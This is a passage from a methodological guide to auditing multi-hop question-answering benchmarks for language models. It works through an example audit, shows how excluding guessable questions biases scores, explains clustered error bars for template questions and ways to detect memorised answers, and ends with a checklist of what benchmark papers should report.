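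10% + 0.05 × 90% = 14.5%

which is almost half as high again as the true one. The builder should check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, both acceptances and rejections, and use the same version of the judge for every model.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a builder has 1,000 two-hop questions and wants to know how well one model combines facts from memory.

1. **Check the questions against the graph.** A total of 100 fail because they have a wrong answer, a second answer or a shorter route. The builder does this before testing the model, so its results can't influence which questions stay.
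2. **Ask for the single facts.** The model knows both hops in 600 of the remaining 900 questions.
3. **Ask the full questions.** It answers 240 of the 600 correctly, or 40%.
4. **Blank out the head entity.** It still gives the right answer to 90 of those 240. Excluding them leaves 150 correct out of 510, or 29%.

The last step follows the rule Yang and colleagues use for SOCRATES. They exclude a guessable question only if the model also answered the full version correctly. The rule therefore removes only correct answers, which lowers the score.

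To see by how much, the builder also has to run the blanked prompt on the 360 questions that the model got wrong. Suppose the model guesses 30 of those correctly. This can happen when a name in the full prompt misleads the model. For example, it may guess the United States as host of the Olympics when the prompt names nobody, but switch to Japan when the prompt includes a Japanese name. Removing all 120 guessable questions leaves 150 correct answers out of 480, or 31%.

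| Questions counted | Number | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops known | 600 | 240 | 40% |
| Without guessable successes | 510 | 150 | 29% |
| Without any guessable questions | 480 | 150 | 31% |

The bias is only two points here, but it grows with the number of guessable questions the model gets wrong, and collecting more questions wouldn't shrink it. If 300 of the 600 questions were guessable and the model answered half of each group correctly, removing only the guessable questions it got right would give 150 out of 450 (33%), while removing all the guessable questions would give 150 out of 300 (50%).

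The 31% also applies only to questions that the model can't guess. Of all 600 questions, the model may have answered as few as 25% by combining facts, if it guessed all 90 doubtful answers, or as many as 40%, if it guessed none.

If the model correctly answers 60 of the 300 questions with a missing fact, it reaches the answer by another route about 20% of the time. But in some of those 60 cases, the model may have stored the fact and failed the single-hop question because of its wording.

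The numbers at every step will be different for a second model. To compare models fairly, Yang and colleagues use only questions where every model knows both facts and none has a guessable or unusable answer. This shared set shrinks with each added model. If each of five models knew both hops in two thirds of the 900 questions, independently of the others, only about 119 questions would be left. Real models tend to know the same famous facts, so more questions would remain, but they would be the easier ones.

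### Error bars when questions share a template

A score of 40% on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000) = 1.5 points

and a 95% interval of about 3 points on either side. Template questions are not independent. If a model misreads one template, it may get all 50 questions made from it wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this by treating related questions as a cluster. If s is the score on a question, s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, then

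clustered standard error = √(sum over clusters of [sum of (s − s̄) within the cluster]²) ÷ n

When questions in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary standard error.

Now suppose the 1,000 questions come from 20 templates with 50 questions each. The model scores 70% on ten of the templates and 10% on the other ten, so its average is still 40%. Each template's total is 15 correct answers above or below the expected 20, and the standard error is

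√(20 × 15²) ÷ 1,000 = 6.7 points

The interval now runs from 27% to 53%, about 13 points on either side. A set of only about 53 independent questions would give the same precision (0.24 ÷ 0.067²). Even this interval is slightly too narrow, because the formula tends to understate the error when there are as few as 20 clusters.

The wide interval describes how the score might change with 20 new templates of the same kind. If the builder only wants to know how the score might change with other entities in these 20 templates, the interval is just 2.4 points on either side. A paper should state which interval it reports, and claims about multi-hop reasoning in general need the wide one.

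Questions can share a bridge entity as well as a template. The year questions in SOCRATES rely on events such as the Nobel Prizes and the modern Olympics, so all 6,975 of them can draw on only about 130 different years. A model that is unsure what happened in 1954 may miss dozens of questions. The interval of less than a point for GPT-4o's score on year questions assumes that the questions are independent, so it is probably too narrow. When groupings overlap like this, a simple precaution is to calculate the error for each grouping and report the largest.

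Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty. Suppose one scores 40% and the other 44% on 1,000 independent questions. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a difference of 4 points, give or take 4.3, which could be chance. But if the first model alone got 60 questions right and the second alone got 100, comparing their results question by question narrows the margin to 2.5 points, so the second model is probably better. Template clusters would widen this margin too. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from a table of individual results.

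Miller estimates that, under fairly typical assumptions, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. A builder with 20 templates would need more templates to reach that number, because adding entities doesn't remove the differences between templates.

A paper should also break results down by relation chain and bridge type, as with countries and years in SOCRATES. In the example, the model scores nowhere near 40% on any single template. Gu and colleagues also check consistency. They group the questions from each template and score the groups twice, first counting a group as correct if the model gets any of its questions right, then only if it gets them all right. A wide gap between the two scores means that the model's success depends heavily on the wording or the entity.

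### After publication

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. To limit this, Yang and colleagues replace the head entities with "e1" in their paper's list of example questions, although the dataset is available online.

*LastingBench* (2025) describes two ways to check for memorised answers in tests that supply text. One is to withhold the text, as in a passage-removal test. The other is to reword the question, or change it so that the old answer is wrong, and see whether the model still answers correctly. For questions built from a knowledge graph, a correct answer without the text is weak evidence of a leak, because the model may have learned the facts from other sources. Rewording can miss leaks, since a model that has memorised a link between Miu Miu and the University of Milan can answer without the original wording.

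A better test uses new questions with the same relation chains and equally well-known entities. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the new ones, it has probably seen the published ones. The new questions can come from a private set or a later snapshot of the graph. A later snapshot suits tests that give the model text or search, but in a closed-book test, a model can't know facts newer than its training data. Even a private set is exposed to some extent when the tester sends it to a company's model.

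When the questions change, scores from different years are no longer directly comparable. Suppose an old model scored 40% on the old questions and gets 34% on the new ones, while a new model scores 46% on the new ones. The real improvement is 12 points, not the 6 points between 40% and 46%, because the new questions are harder. Companies withdraw old models, so the builder should evaluate at least one downloadable model that anyone can run again later.

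Private questions are also harder to check. Outsiders found the faults in WebQSP and PathQuestion because they could read the questions. One compromise is to publish each private set when a new one replaces it.

### What a benchmark paper should report

| Report | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|
| The graph, its snapshot date and any filtering | Outdated keys and missing answers |
| The number of questions that each filter removed | A final set that no longer resembles the original one |
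| The error rate in a sample that two people read | Wrong keys and unclear wording |
| Templates, relation chains and triplets shared by training and test sets | Systems that have learned the wordings |
| Scores for a random walk or for always giving the commonest answer | High scores that take no reasoning |
| Single-hop scores and the number of questions with both facts known | Ignorance that looks like a failure to combine facts |
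| Scores with the head entity blanked or passages removed | Shortcuts |
| The exclusion rule, with scores before and after it | Bias from removing only successes |
| The matching rule, alias lists and hand-checked judge decisions | Right answers marked wrong, and the reverse |
| Scores and question counts for each relation chain and bridge type | An average that reflects the mix of questions |
| The number of clusters and the clustered error | False precision |
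| The full prompt, tools and number of attempts | Differences in setup that look like differences in ability |
| The release date and scores on unpublished questions | Memorised answers |
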